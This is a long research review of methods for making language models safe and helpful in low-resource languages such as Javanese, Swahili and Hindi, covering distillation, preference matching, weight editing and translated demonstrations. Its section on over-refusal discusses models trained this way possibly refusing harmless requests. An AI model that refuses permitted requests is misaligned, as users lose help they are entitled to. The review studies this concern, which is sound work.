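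To check the weighting, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which parts of the answers expressed a safety judgement. On average, tokens in those parts were weighted 1.6 to 1.7 times as heavily as other tokens. On-policy training without the weights accounted for most of the improvement, cutting Llama 3 8B's failure rate from 21.2% to 3.3%. Adding the weights reduced it to 2.0%.

### Results in Javanese and Swahili

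Qin and colleagues trained four models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali versions of questions from XSafety, a set of 2,800 safety questions that professionals translated into other languages. They then tested the models in those four languages and six others, including Javanese and Swahili, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The table shows the on-policy version's failure rates on MultiJail, as percentages. Both harmful answers and invalid ones (garbled or irrelevant) count as failures, so these figures can be higher than the unsafe rates in other studies.

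| Model | Ten languages, before | Ten languages, after | Best rival method | Javanese, before | Javanese, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 32.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 39.4 | 5.1 | 69.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 15.6 | 3.8 | 99.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 19.7 | 16.8 | 94.9 | 67.6 |

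The off-policy version did about as well on Qwen3 but worse on the other three models. The eleven competing methods included SFT, DPO and several variants of DPO, all trained on answers that GPT-4o had written in each training language. Another competing method, adding Wang and colleagues' refusal direction, had worked in their own tests but left Llama 3's failure rate at 22.4%.

The Llama results show strong transfer to languages outside the training set. Training also narrowed the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities by about 30% in those languages, nearly as much as in the four training languages. Some other methods worked well in one new language but badly in another. For example, ORPO, a variant of preference training, cut Llama 3's failure rate to 1.3% in Javanese but raised it to 77.5% in Swahili.

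The Qwen models still failed often in Swahili, mostly because they wrote it so badly. Qwen3's failure rate after MSD was 67.6%, of which 6.7 points were harmful answers and 61 were invalid answers. Qin and colleagues do not give this breakdown for Qwen3 before MSD, so it is unclear whether the training made its Swahili answers less harmful. In one example, the model before MSD misread a question about selling a daughter for sex as one about money for her wedding, then repeated a meaningless phrase. After MSD, the model correctly identified the request as possibly illegal in its English reasoning, but its Swahili answer was still nonsense.

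MSD's lead over other methods depends partly on the judge. When GPT-4o judged Qwen3's answers to a second set of harmful questions, the failure rate was 7.6% after on-policy MSD and 9.1% after SDRRL. When GPT-5.5 judged the same answers, the rates were 4.2% and 4.6%. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on more than 97% of the 1,956 answers they checked, but they read English machine translations, so they could not assess whether the refusals were in natural Javanese.

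On-policy MSD largely preserved the models' general ability. It left Llama 3's score on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, unchanged at 48.2%, while SFT cut it to 17.7%. On-policy MSD also raised Llama 3's score on MGSM, a multilingual set of school maths problems, from 56.0% to 58.1%. Qwen3's maths score rose by nine points, with the largest gains in English and Chinese. SFT produced a similar rise, so the gain may come from a change in how the model presents its answers rather than from better reasoning.

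### What the teacher has to see

Qin and colleagues also tested which parts of the teacher's prompt matter. For Llama 3, both the English question and the instruction to reason were necessary. With only the English question, its failure rate fell to 7.0%, but its maths score collapsed to 16%. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal instead gave a failure rate of 11.6% and cut the knowledge score to 18.6%. For Qwen3, the instruction alone cut the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding the English question lowered it only to 10.0%.

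MSD avoids the cost of writing answers, which Qin and colleagues put at $450 to $1,200 for the rival training methods, but it still needs accurate translations of the questions, which are hard to get in some languages. The XSafety translations had gone through two rounds of professional proofreading. Training Llama 3 on one processor took 2.1 hours with MSD and 1.35 hours with DPO, but when each method had only 30 minutes, MSD reached a failure rate of 2.7%, compared with 11.1% for DPO.

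### Matching the English preference for safe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, had already used English behaviour as a target, but their method needs both a safe and an unsafe answer to every question. It measures how strongly the model favours the safe one:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

This reward gap is the average log-probability per token of the safe answer $y_w$ minus that of the unsafe answer $y_l$. In English, Llama 3.1-8B had an average gap of 1.58, so each token of the safe answer was typically almost five times as probable as a token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the two answers were almost equally probable per token.

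Ordinary preference training always rewards a wider gap, even when a bad translation has blurred the difference between the answers. MPO instead moves the gap in each language towards the gap that the original model had for the same pair in English:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}_{\mathrm{target}} - \mathrm{RG}_{\mathrm{English}})^2 + \|h - h_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2\right]$$

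The constant $\beta$ scales the gap in the target language. The second term keeps $h$, the model's internal representation of the English question, close to its original value $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages with Google Translate, for a total of 700 pairs. Training on these pairs cut Llama 3.1-8B's average failure rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%, and its rate in Swahili from 37.8% to 10.8%. DPO on the same pairs left the Swahili rate at 37.1%. Scores for general ability changed little.

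MPO did less well when Qin and colleagues used it to train Llama 3 on pairs written by GPT-4o. The average failure rate fell from 21.2% to 11.8%, but the rate in Bengali rose from 14.0% to 22.2%. The model and the data both differed from those in the original study, so it is unclear which caused the weaker result.

### Swapping layers between two models

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 general examples in the target language, then combined the two layer by layer. For each layer, they compared how much each kind of training had changed the parameters, relative to the changes elsewhere in the same copy. They took the layer from whichever copy had clearly changed more by this measure, and averaged the two versions if neither had.

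Merging needs no training, but preparing the two models takes far more target-language data than MSD or MPO does. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1-8B's answers on MultiJail that Gemma 3 27B classified as unsafe.

| Language | Original model | Language model | Merged model | English safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8 | 57.9 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Bengali | 42.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 20.0 |
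| Telugu | 47.4 | 49.3 | 32.6 | 31.5 |
| Swahili | 55.9 | 58.5 | 48.8 | 33.4 |

Merging repaired the damage that language training had done to safety, but the English safety model was safer than the merged model in all four languages, which is another case of English training transferring unaided. The merged model scored slightly higher than the English safety model on reading comprehension (56.2% against 54.2%) and maths (50.2% against 48.7%), but the original model did about as well on these tests. Merging is therefore worthwhile mainly for someone who needs a skill that the language-trained model has gained and the tests do not measure.

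On Qwen3-8B, merging did not help in Swahili, where the unsafe rate went from 72.9% to 74.3%. The Swahili figures are uncertain. Gemma rated 48.8% of the merged Llama model's Swahili answers as unsafe, while a second AI judge, Qwen3Guard, rated only 13.6% as unsafe. On 50 Swahili requests, Gemma matched human labels 64% of the time and Qwen3Guard 70%. The human labellers read the answers in Korean translation.

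### Editing the weights directly

Researchers can also change a model's weights by solving an equation instead of training. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first looked for neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless questions. They then calculated a change $\Delta W$ to the weights of those neurons alone:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\; \|X_{\mathrm{harm}}\Delta W - D\|^2 + \gamma\|X_{\mathrm{safe}}\Delta W\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta W\|^2$$

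$X_{\mathrm{harm}}$ holds the model's internal representations of harmful questions in the target language, and $D$ is the difference between the activations they produce and those that English produces. The first term closes that difference. The second keeps the edit from affecting the representations of harmless questions, $X_{\mathrm{safe}}$. The third keeps the edit small, and the constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance among the three terms.

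To illustrate the trade-off with single numbers, let the harmful input be 1, the difference to close be 2 and $\gamma$ be 1, and ignore the third term. If the harmless input is 0, the best edit is 2, which closes the whole difference. If the harmless input is also 1, the best edit is only 1, because any change for harmful questions affects harmless ones equally. The method therefore works best where the model already represents harmful and harmless questions differently.

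The full problem also has an exact solution, even with a limit on the complexity of $\Delta W$. Computing the edit requires translated harmful and harmless questions but no answers. On 313 translated requests, the edit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. MPO alone reduced them more, to 25 and 17, and using both methods reduced them to 11 in each language. The edit helped Llama 3.2-1B less, with unsafe answers falling from 179 to 144 in Bengali but rising slightly in Hebrew, from 109 to 115.

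General ability mostly held steady, but this depended on the choice of example questions. Liang and colleagues used two groups of questions. When they left one out, Llama 3.2-1B's maths score fell from about 18% to either 11% or almost zero, depending on the group.

All these methods take English as the reference. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead looked for safety neurons in each language separately and kept those found in every language. These made up 0.12% of the neurons they examined in Qwen3-8B. Switching them off raised the model's average unsafe rate on MultiJail from 16% to 69%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

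Xie and colleagues then restricted safety training to the outputs of the shared neurons. The average rate over four languages fell from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 10.2% to 1.4% for Gemma 2 9B. They list MPO at 5.1% and 7.2%, but their MPO figures for each language are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published, even though the two papers give different rates for the untrained models. The two methods were probably not tested under the same conditions, so the small difference on Llama is weak evidence of which is better.

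### Where English is the wrong target

Zhao and colleagues justify their English target by arguing that safety guidelines are universal principles, and leave values that differ between cultures to future work. The argument is reasonable for a request for help building a bomb, but weaker where the danger depends on local circumstances. Suppose someone asks in Javanese for a message accusing a neighbour of black magic. In English, this may look like a request for a ghost story, but in some villages the accusation could get the neighbour attacked. An MSD teacher that treats the English version as harmless would train the student to write the message.

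The safety tests in these studies could not reveal this problem because all their harmful requests came from English collections. GPT-5.2 responded less safely to Akinode and colleagues' African versions of requests, even in English, so a teacher working from the English text would have passed on some of those failures.

English can also be a poor target, because some models are less safe in English than in other languages. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the English reward gap with the Bengali one, a weaker target, Llama 3.1-8B's average failure rate rose from 32% to 58%. For Qwen2.5, which was trained on a great deal of Chinese, a Chinese target worked better than an English one.

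MSD is less exposed to this problem because its teacher reasons about the question before answering. Qwen3 normally failed on 13.7% of English questions, but the teacher failed on only 5.7% of questions across ten languages. Training cut the student's English failure rate to 1.0%, so the method improved English behaviour as well as copying it. The safest language is not always the best one to teach from. Qwen3 was safer in Chinese than in English before training, yet a Chinese-language teacher led to a slightly higher average failure rate, 11.8% compared with 10.0% for an English one. Qin and colleagues still warn that a model with weak safeguards in the teacher's language could pass on its failures or make them worse.

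Training only in English may not be enough either. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* reports that a model trained on translated reasoning often did better than one trained only in English, even on English tests.

A good English target also helps little when the model cannot understand the question. An MSD teacher can use the English version, but the trained student gets only the Swahili. If the student cannot tell a harmful Swahili question from a harmless one, it can lower its failure rate only by refusing both.

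### Whether the models refuse too much

The main experiments on MPO, layer swapping and weight editing did not measure over-refusal. Liang and colleagues use harmless questions in their calculation but test the edited models only on harmful requests, maths and general knowledge. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher might refuse too often. Their appendix refers to tests on harmless questions, but its tables cover only harmful questions and general ability.

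MSD may make a model more inclined to refuse requests in general. All of its training questions come from a safety test, so the student gets little practice in answering ordinary requests. After training, Llama 3 also failed less often than its own teacher (2.0% compared with 3.8%). Copying alone would not explain this, but a greater tendency to refuse could.

Stable scores in maths and general knowledge do not rule out excessive refusal, because few exam questions sound dangerous. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on harmless data in nine languages and found that safety could change without a matching change in general ability, with some models complying too readily and others refusing too much. A better check would use harmless Javanese questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process or which household chemicals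 to keep apart.

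## Hindi: translated examples, and how few examples are enough

If a thousand good demonstrations could align a model, a small team could write them in almost any language. Three studies from 2023 and early 2024 suggested that a thousand might be enough, and that a few dozen, or even three, might do for some purposes. All three studies used base models that already handled the test languages well.

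### A thousand English examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

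The model was less reliable on safety. Only 13 of the demonstrations showed how to refuse a harmful request. Developers now often fill this gap with refusals written by models. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

Later work supported the hypothesis for style but not for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The first solved 14.7% of the problems in a school maths test and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it rated the first copy's answer better 84% of the time and the second's less than 1% of the time. LIMA's main evidence also came from comparisons of this kind, which can reward a pleasant style over a correct answer.

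Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$ according to a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8.

A model can instead learn some of that reasoning later, through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026) found that a few demonstrations of form alone were enough to prepare a model of about one billion parameters for this stage, which then improved its reasoning. This works where a program can check the final answer, as it can in maths but not in advice about a burn.

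### Forty examples in eleven languages

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, asked how many examples a model needs in languages other than English. They started with PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, and 4,640 English demonstrations, including LIMA's. They used Google Translate to translate the demonstrations into 11 languages, including Hindi and Swahili.

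For each language, the researchers trained one model on the full translated set of several thousand examples and others on mixtures that were mostly English. A larger PaLM 2 model then compared each mixture-trained model's answers in that language with those of the model trained on the full set. Ties counted as half a win, so a score of 50% meant that the two models did equally well.

Replacing 40 English examples with translated ones, fewer than four per language, substantially raised the scores in the 11 languages. In a second experiment, the researchers used only five languages besides English, and scores also rose in six languages, including Hindi, that were absent from the training examples. Training on two, three or four languages instead of one helped these unseen languages, but adding more languages helped little. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues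 (2023) had already found that a single model trained on translations into several languages could match or beat a separate model for each.

The scores of Shaham and colleagues are weak evidence about natural wording, because both models in each comparison were trained on machine translations and the test questions were also translated. All 12 languages were among the 50 with the most text in PaLM 2's pretraining data. The researchers found only a weak correlation (0.22) between a language's share of that data and how well training in it carried over to other languages. This correlation concerns how useful a language is to train in, not how much it benefits from training in others, and it covers no language outside the top 50.

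### Three examples in a prompt

URIAL, from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), aligns a base model without further training. The developer puts a general instruction and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all, before every question, and the model responds in the same style.

The idea came from comparing a base model with its aligned version. Lin and colleagues took answers by Llama 2 7B Chat and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The token was the base model's first choice 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. Those outside the top three were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry". But the base model always saw the aligned model's answer up to that point, which made agreement easier. A few tokens can also change an answer greatly, since "sorry" at the start may turn all of it into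 a refusal.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored 4.33 with URIAL and 4.47 after full alignment, so the method worked better with a stronger base model.

URIAL looked weaker on MT-Bench, which scores a first answer and a follow-up from 1 to 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reported 5.75 for Llama 3 8B with URIAL and 7.86 for the official aligned version. Even the base version of GPT-4 scored only 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the aligned version. The gap was largest on follow-up questions. Part of URIAL's success came from the settings used to choose each token. With those settings, Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on first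 answers without any examples and 6.99 with URIAL's three examples.

With the same high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. Someone with only a few demonstrations can therefore try putting them in a prompt first.

### What the examples cannot supply

If demonstrations mainly select from abilities a model already has, the number needed depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A base model that knows English well can already write a good answer to a question about a burn, so the demonstrations only have to make it answer that way consistently. In isiZulu, the same model may not know the words it needs, or may not know them well enough to form a sentence.

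Two earlier cases fit this pattern. Samuel and colleagues found 1,000 English conversations enough for their Norwegian model, while Lombard and colleagues' isiXhosa model needed more than three worked examples in the prompt. The models differed in data, but the isiXhosa model was also far smaller, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text.

A small set of demonstrations cannot make up for missing text either. LIMA's examples contain about 750,000 tokens. The isiZulu corpus of Lombard and colleagues, though small by pretraining standards, is more than 400 times as large.

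Even the language of the answer may depend on pretraining. Shaham and colleagues found that their PaLM 2 models always replied in the language of the question, whichever language they had been trained on. Earlier studies of LLaMA had not found this, and Shaham and colleagues suspect the difference is due to PaLM 2's more multilingual pretraining.

### Translating demonstrations into Hindi

Hindi has far more text than isiZulu but much less instruction data than English. In July 2025, Paul, Kamath and colleagues tried to fill this gap with large-scale translation in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*. The NVIDIA team started with Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and about 200,000 English demonstrations.

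Ordinary machine translation can damage a demonstration by translating parts that should stay as they are. The team therefore had another language model, Llama-3.1-405B, translate only the ordinary prose. They instructed it to leave unchanged computer code, web and email addresses, file paths, mathematical symbols, technical abbreviations and formatting tags, along with any example whose meaning would change in translation. The instructions do not mention personal names, which left their handling to the model.

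This invented example shows the difference. The English answer shows someone called Anna how to display a total in the programming language Python.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| English | Anna, the total is x + y. To show it, write `print(total)` and save the file as `bill.py`. |
| Fully translated | अन्ना, कुल राशि क + ख है। इसे दिखाने के लिए `छापें(कुल)` लिखें और फ़ाइल को `बिल.py` के नाम से सहेजें। |
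| Selectively translated | अन्ना, कुल राशि x + y है। इसे दिखाने के लिए `print(total)` लिखें और फ़ाइल को `bill.py` के नाम से सहेजें। |

The full translation replaces `print` with the Hindi verb for printing, which Python does not recognise, so the program fails. It also changes the letters in the formula and the name of the file. The selective version leaves all three unchanged. Both versions write Anna's name in Hindi script, which does no harm here. Good translation software would often leave the code alone too, so the middle row shows the worst case.

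Llama also translated each prompt or answer as a whole, whereas Google's service typically works line by line and can lose the connection between sentences. One of Llama's rules, to leave the content of tables and bulleted lists unchanged, may have been too broad, because following it literally would leave many answers largely in English.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so a safety classifier picked out these examples, about 5% of the data, and Google Translate handled them all. Without this step, the Hindi data would have lost many of the examples that teach a model to refuse.

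### Filtering and mixing

Another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, compared each translation with the original and scored it from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiomatic phrasing, terminology and formatting. Paul and colleagues kept only translations that scored 5 on every criterion. A second check tested whether the translated answer still suited the translated prompt. The two filters removed about half of the Hindi data, leaving 100,000 demonstrations from Llama and 90,000 from Google.

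For SFT, the researchers combined all 200,000 English demonstrations with 20,000 to 200,000 Hindi ones. They then trained the model with DPO on English preference pairs and Hindi translations of such pairs. They tested it on school maths problems, on instructions that a program can check (such as a length limit), and on open questions, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the results after SFT, before DPO.

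| Hindi examples added | Maths (%), selective | Maths (%), Google | Instructions (%), selective | Instructions (%), Google | Open questions, selective | Open questions, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 30.1 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| 20,000 | 38.7 | 36.3 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 4.12 | 4.02 |
| 60,000 | 42.2 | 38.4 | 45.4 | 45.0 | 4.29 | 4.13 |
| 100,000 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 4.15 | 3.98 |
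| 200,000, unfiltered | 43.4 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 4.18 | 4.05 |

The first 20,000 Hindi examples brought most of the improvement, and Paul and colleagues estimate that gains level off at about 60,000. That is far more than the 40 examples in Shaham and colleagues' study, but the two studies measured different things. The 40 examples improved a judge's opinion of open-ended answers, whereas the largest gain in Hindi was in maths, where Raghavendra and colleagues would also expect more data to help.

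The paper concludes that selective translation consistently beat Google's translations. With filtered data, it did so on all four tests, including one of conversation. But with the full 200,000 unfiltered examples, Google's translations did better on three of the four. Many of the differences are also small. The instruction test has 848 prompts, so chance alone could easily move a score by one or two points, and the conversation test used only 40. Selective translation probably helps when data is limited, but its advantage in maths had almost vanished by 100,000 examples.

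Adding English demonstrations helped more when there were fewer Hindi examples. With 20,000 Hindi examples, adding the English set raised the share of maths problems solved from 29.5% to 38.7% and the instruction-following score from 36.6% to 45.4%. With 100,000 Hindi examples, it added only one or two points on either test. Some of the benefit may come from having more examples, because the researchers did not hold the total constant.

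English training carried over better to following Hindi instructions than to answering open questions in Hindi. The model trained only in English followed Hindi instructions about as well as one trained on 60,000 Hindi examples alone (44.2% and 44.1%). On open questions, the English-only model scored 3.71, while one trained on 20,000 Hindi examples alone scored 4.02. A length limit works the same way in any language, but a good answer to an open question also needs good Hindi.

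Filtering made little difference overall. After both SFT and DPO, the model trained on filtered Llama translations solved 43.4% of the maths problems and followed 55.5% of the instructions, compared with 44.3% and 57.1% for the model trained on unfiltered ones. The filtered model did better on the conversation test (4.97 against 4.51 out of 10), but with Google's translations the unfiltered model scored higher. Filtering also halved the data, which saves computing time. A random half might have done just as well, but the researchers did not test one.

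The preference stage affected instruction following more than any translation choice did. With unfiltered data, DPO raised the score by 12 points for Google's translations and 13 for Llama's.

### Translationese and foreign assumptions

The main objection to translated demonstrations is that a model learns to imitate the phrasing of translated text along with the answers. For example, a word-for-word Hindi translation of "take a shower" is "शावर लें", but a native speaker would more naturally use the verb for bathing. Such phrasing is called translationese, a word that *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) traces to a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Simple classifiers can tell translated text from native text and identify the language it was translated from.

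Experiments with Swedish suggest that the damage is real. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, Kunz (2026) trained some models from scratch and adapted others from English, checking at intervals whether they preferred idiomatic Swedish to wording that was merely acceptable. This preference took a long time to develop, and models lost it quickly. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* cites Kunz as evidence that training on translated instructions weakens the preference.

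Selective translation only partly addresses this problem. Models trained on Llama's translations scored 4.50 out of 5 for fluency, and those trained on Google's scored about 4.4. But the AI model that judged fluency had also filtered the data, and its scores may favor the translator's style of Hindi because both are Llama models.

Some content is wrong for Hindi readers even when it is translated well. For example, an English demonstration might tell someone with a serious burn to dial 911. An exact Hindi translation would get full marks for accuracy, but India's emergency number is 112. Translation can also make a task meaningless. If an English exercise asks the model to correct "He go to school", a fluent Hindi translation may contain no mistake to correct.

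Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of translation errors from those of foreign content. They took demonstrations that native speakers had written in Chinese and Russian and translated them into English and back, which kept the local content but introduced two rounds of translation errors. They compared these with English demonstrations translated once, which had fewer errors but foreign content.

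On a test of knowledge about China, the twice-translated data did better in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. In Russian, with only 423 examples, it did better in six of ten. Local content therefore seems to matter more than clean translation, at least in Chinese. But Chinese and Russian both have good translation systems, and in isiZulu translation errors could well be the larger problem.

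Chen and colleagues also compared demonstrations written by native speakers with translated ones. Native demonstrations had no clear advantage on translated tests of maths and general knowledge, but a large one on some open-ended questions. Gemma 7B scored 216 out of 250 after training on native demonstrations and about 150 after training on translated ones. This gap appeared mainly when the questions were translated and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It shrank or disappeared when native speakers wrote the questions or when another judge was used. A developer who tests only on translated exams could miss the advantage of native data, though its size is uncertain.

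Several newer projects try to keep the low cost of translation while correcting its faults. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) adapts each example to the target language so that the task still works. *The Art of Asking* (2025) has a model rewrite translated prompts to make them more natural, and reports much better results than with plain translation. *LuxIT* (2025) has a model generate questions and answers about texts written in Luxembourgish. Training on these generally improved comprehension of formal Luxembourgish, but the smallest models gave mixed results. All these methods need a model that already writes the language well.

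Another option is to show the model no translated answers, as Samuel and colleagues did when they used reinforcement learning to make a Norwegian model more fluent.

### Demonstrations by native speakers

Native speakers who write their own prompts and answers avoid translationese and can draw on local knowledge. For the *Aya Dataset*, 2,997 volunteers produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages over a year, an average of about 68 per volunteer, but the work was hard to spread evenly.

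Singh and colleagues set out to cover 101 languages, and people registered for 134. They left out any language with fewer than 50 contributions. Volunteers were active on five days on average, mostly soon after joining. Of the final examples, 138,844 are new prompts and answers, and the rest are improved versions of existing ones. Only 7,757 began as machine translations.

The same project also assembled 513 million examples, about 2,500 times as many as in the human-written set, by translating existing datasets and fitting others into templates. Volunteers could not write that many, but LIMA suggests that they may not need to if the base model is strong and the goal is mainly to teach format and style.

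A language's average also doesn't show how few people may have contributed to it. The median language had 15 contributors, but Sindhi and isiZulu each had only one, so a model trained on either set would learn one person's style, opinions and mistakes. Kurdish has 79 examples, fewer than the 100 or so that Raghavendra and colleagues needed just to teach a model the format of an answer. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has the most examples, well over three times as many as Spanish or Chinese has for training.

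Hindi is in a better position. Its work was among the most evenly spread across contributors, and India had more registered volunteers than any other country. Machine translation into Hindi is also good, so developers can use either approach or combine them. For Wolof, a West African language with little text online, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) combined them out of necessity. The developers mixed native bilingual material with Google translations after two native speakers had rated 50 translated sentences for meaning and quality. They consider the translations imperfect but usable, and not a replacement for text by Wolof speakers.

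## Preference-only training: comparisons without model answers

Comparisons are usually cheaper than demonstrations because it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Samuel and colleagues cite evidence that this is also true of language models, which can often predict which of two answers people will prefer even when they could not have written one as good. A developer short of demonstrations might therefore skip SFT and train on comparisons alone.

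Skipping SFT could also produce a better model. A model that never imitates translated answers cannot pick up translationese from them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *DeepSeek-R1*: people who write out solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to them, so a model that imitates those solutions may reason less well than it could.

When a base model rarely produces good answers, the judge has few to choose from. Almost every study of preference-only training therefore keeps some demonstrations, whether in English or in the training of another model.

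### One good answer in a thousand

Suppose a base model gives an acceptable answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a developer draws eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. About 992 of the prompts will have no acceptable answer, and about one in 500 of the possible pairs will contain one. The Norwegian judges took at least three minutes per pair. At that speed, a person would need about 25 hours to reach a pair with an acceptable answer, and could write a demonstration far sooner.

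An AI judge works faster but faces the same shortage. For each of the eight answers to a prompt, Samuel and colleagues calculated an advantage from the judge's scores:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

$r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the scores in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If seven answers score 2 out of 10 and the eighth scores 9, the eighth has an advantage of 2.5 and the others −0.35 each, so a single good answer has a strong effect. But the eighth answer would have the same advantage if it scored only 3, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Training therefore pushes just as hard towards a bad answer that the judge scored slightly higher than seven other bad ones.

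A short SFT stage helps by making good answers more common. If it raised the share of acceptable answers from 0.1% to 20%, about 83% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one acceptable answer.

### Starting an answer with a smaller model

A small amount of SFT may help a lot because the hardest part of a good answer is the beginning. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, took good answers to more than 700 prompts and kept the first 100 tokens of each. They had large base models write nine other openings for each prompt, then ranked all ten by the probability the base model assigned to them. The good openings ranked only around the middle. Given a good opening, however, the base model could predict the rest of the answer much more easily, and most of the improvement came within the first few tokens.

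Song and colleagues used this result to avoid training the large model. In their method, weak-to-strong decoding, a small aligned model drafts the answer and the base model takes over once it assigns the draft a high enough probability, by default an average of at least 0.8 per token over six tokens. With a draft model of 3 billion parameters, Llama 3 70B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open questions, rose from 2.2% to 20.9%, compared with 6.4% using URIAL's example answers. Accuracy on school maths problems stayed at 82.2%.

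Some of the gain may come from the small model itself. It could write up to 512 tokens before the switch, and settings that let it write more of the answer gave better results on AlpacaEval 2. It also started as one of Meta's instruction-tuned models, so the method still depends on demonstrations, but for training a smaller model. For isiZulu, a developer would still need a small model that could begin an answer well.

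### Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2025, had no SFT stage. Guo and colleagues started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and gave it problems in maths, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the required format, so training needed no human or AI judge. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

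The base model already answered some questions correctly, as this kind of training requires. If it had a 15.6% chance of success on every question, 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. The true share is lower because some questions are much harder than others, but the model still had many successes to learn from. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining text. That text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so pretraining had already provided something like demonstrations.

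Reinforcement learning left other skills undeveloped. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and the reward did not penalize this. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. To make a more usable model, called DeepSeek-R1, the company brought back SFT, starting with thousands of conversational examples. It also added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly less accurate. After SFT on the conversational examples, the IFEval score rose to 71.7% but AIME accuracy fell to 59.0%. Further SFT and reinforcement learning raised IFEval to 83.3% and AIME to 79.8%.

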